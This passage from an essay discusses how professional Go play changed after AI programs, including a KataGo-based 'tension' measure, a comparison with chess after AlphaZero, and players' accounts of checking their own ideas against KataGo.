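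Much of what professionals learned doesn't appear in the first two moves. The 3-3 invasion, for instance, answers a stone already in the corner and usually comes after the players have claimed all four corners. Beheim found a similar jump and return in moves three to five, but those moves are also very early in the game.

Cerioli and colleagues looked at much more of the game, using professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "tension", or how much the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere. To calculate it, they added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed. They gave groups and disputed areas a stronger link if their forecasts changed together, especially if they were close to each other. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which is high when one move can affect many parts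 of the board.

Tension peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its old level, so at least one change in how professionals play has lasted. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from AI. They argue that stronger play alone can't explain it, because among amateurs tension is highest in beginners' games and falls with skill.

This explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because the rise began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues connect the rise with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but Choi and colleagues' chart shows Crazy Stone nearly 2,000 rating points below the best professionals, who probably had little to learn from it. Something else, perhaps the growth of online games, had probably started to change professional play, and the later programs may have added to the change.

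Chess players showed no comparable jump after AlphaZero. Beheim, citing Bilalić and colleagues, writes that young players improved noticeably in the years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but that neither Stockfish nor AlphaZero clearly had that effect. By 2017, chess professionals had been training with strong programs for many years. They also could not use AlphaZero to analyze their own games.

### Principles, questions and disagreements

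Nate Morse thinks professionals now rely less on long memorised openings than they did before AI. In his interview with Lantz, he says opening study is more about principles than exact sequences. A player who understands how a program approaches an opening can outplay an opponent without knowing the full sequence. Players still have to learn a few sequences move by move, including the one Shin Jinseo used against KataGo.

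Morse says that when he studies, he might guess that a different move would gain half a point, and then check the move with KataGo. If KataGo's evaluation shows the move losing three points instead, he tries to work out why and changes his theory. This is a small version of the test for a transferable explanation, because a wrong idea leads to a wrong prediction in the next position. Morse thinks many weaker players skip the guess, look up KataGo's move first, and become far too confident that it is the only right one.

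Choi and colleagues quote the professional player Shin Jinseo as saying that players used to replay a game together to find the mistakes, but that this became almost meaningless once a program could show them where the winning probability dropped. The drop shows which move was wrong, but players still have to work out why.

According to Morse, top players no longer apply most of what they learn from AI in their games against other people. This seems to conflict with the reports that their first 50 moves often match a program's, unless he mainly means later play. Players would have good reason to ignore a program at that stage, because a move that KataGo rates half a point higher may need 30 accurate follow-up moves, and a person who can't find them is better off with a simpler plan.

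Morse recalls that Shin, in commentaries on his world championship games, sometimes called KataGo's recommended move an error and named a different move as correct. Shin could not have copied those judgements from KataGo's recommendation, so if he was right, they are better evidence of understanding than any number of matching moves. A much longer search by KataGo might show whether he was right in some of these cases. In a study that scores players by their agreement with KataGo, these judgements would lower his score.
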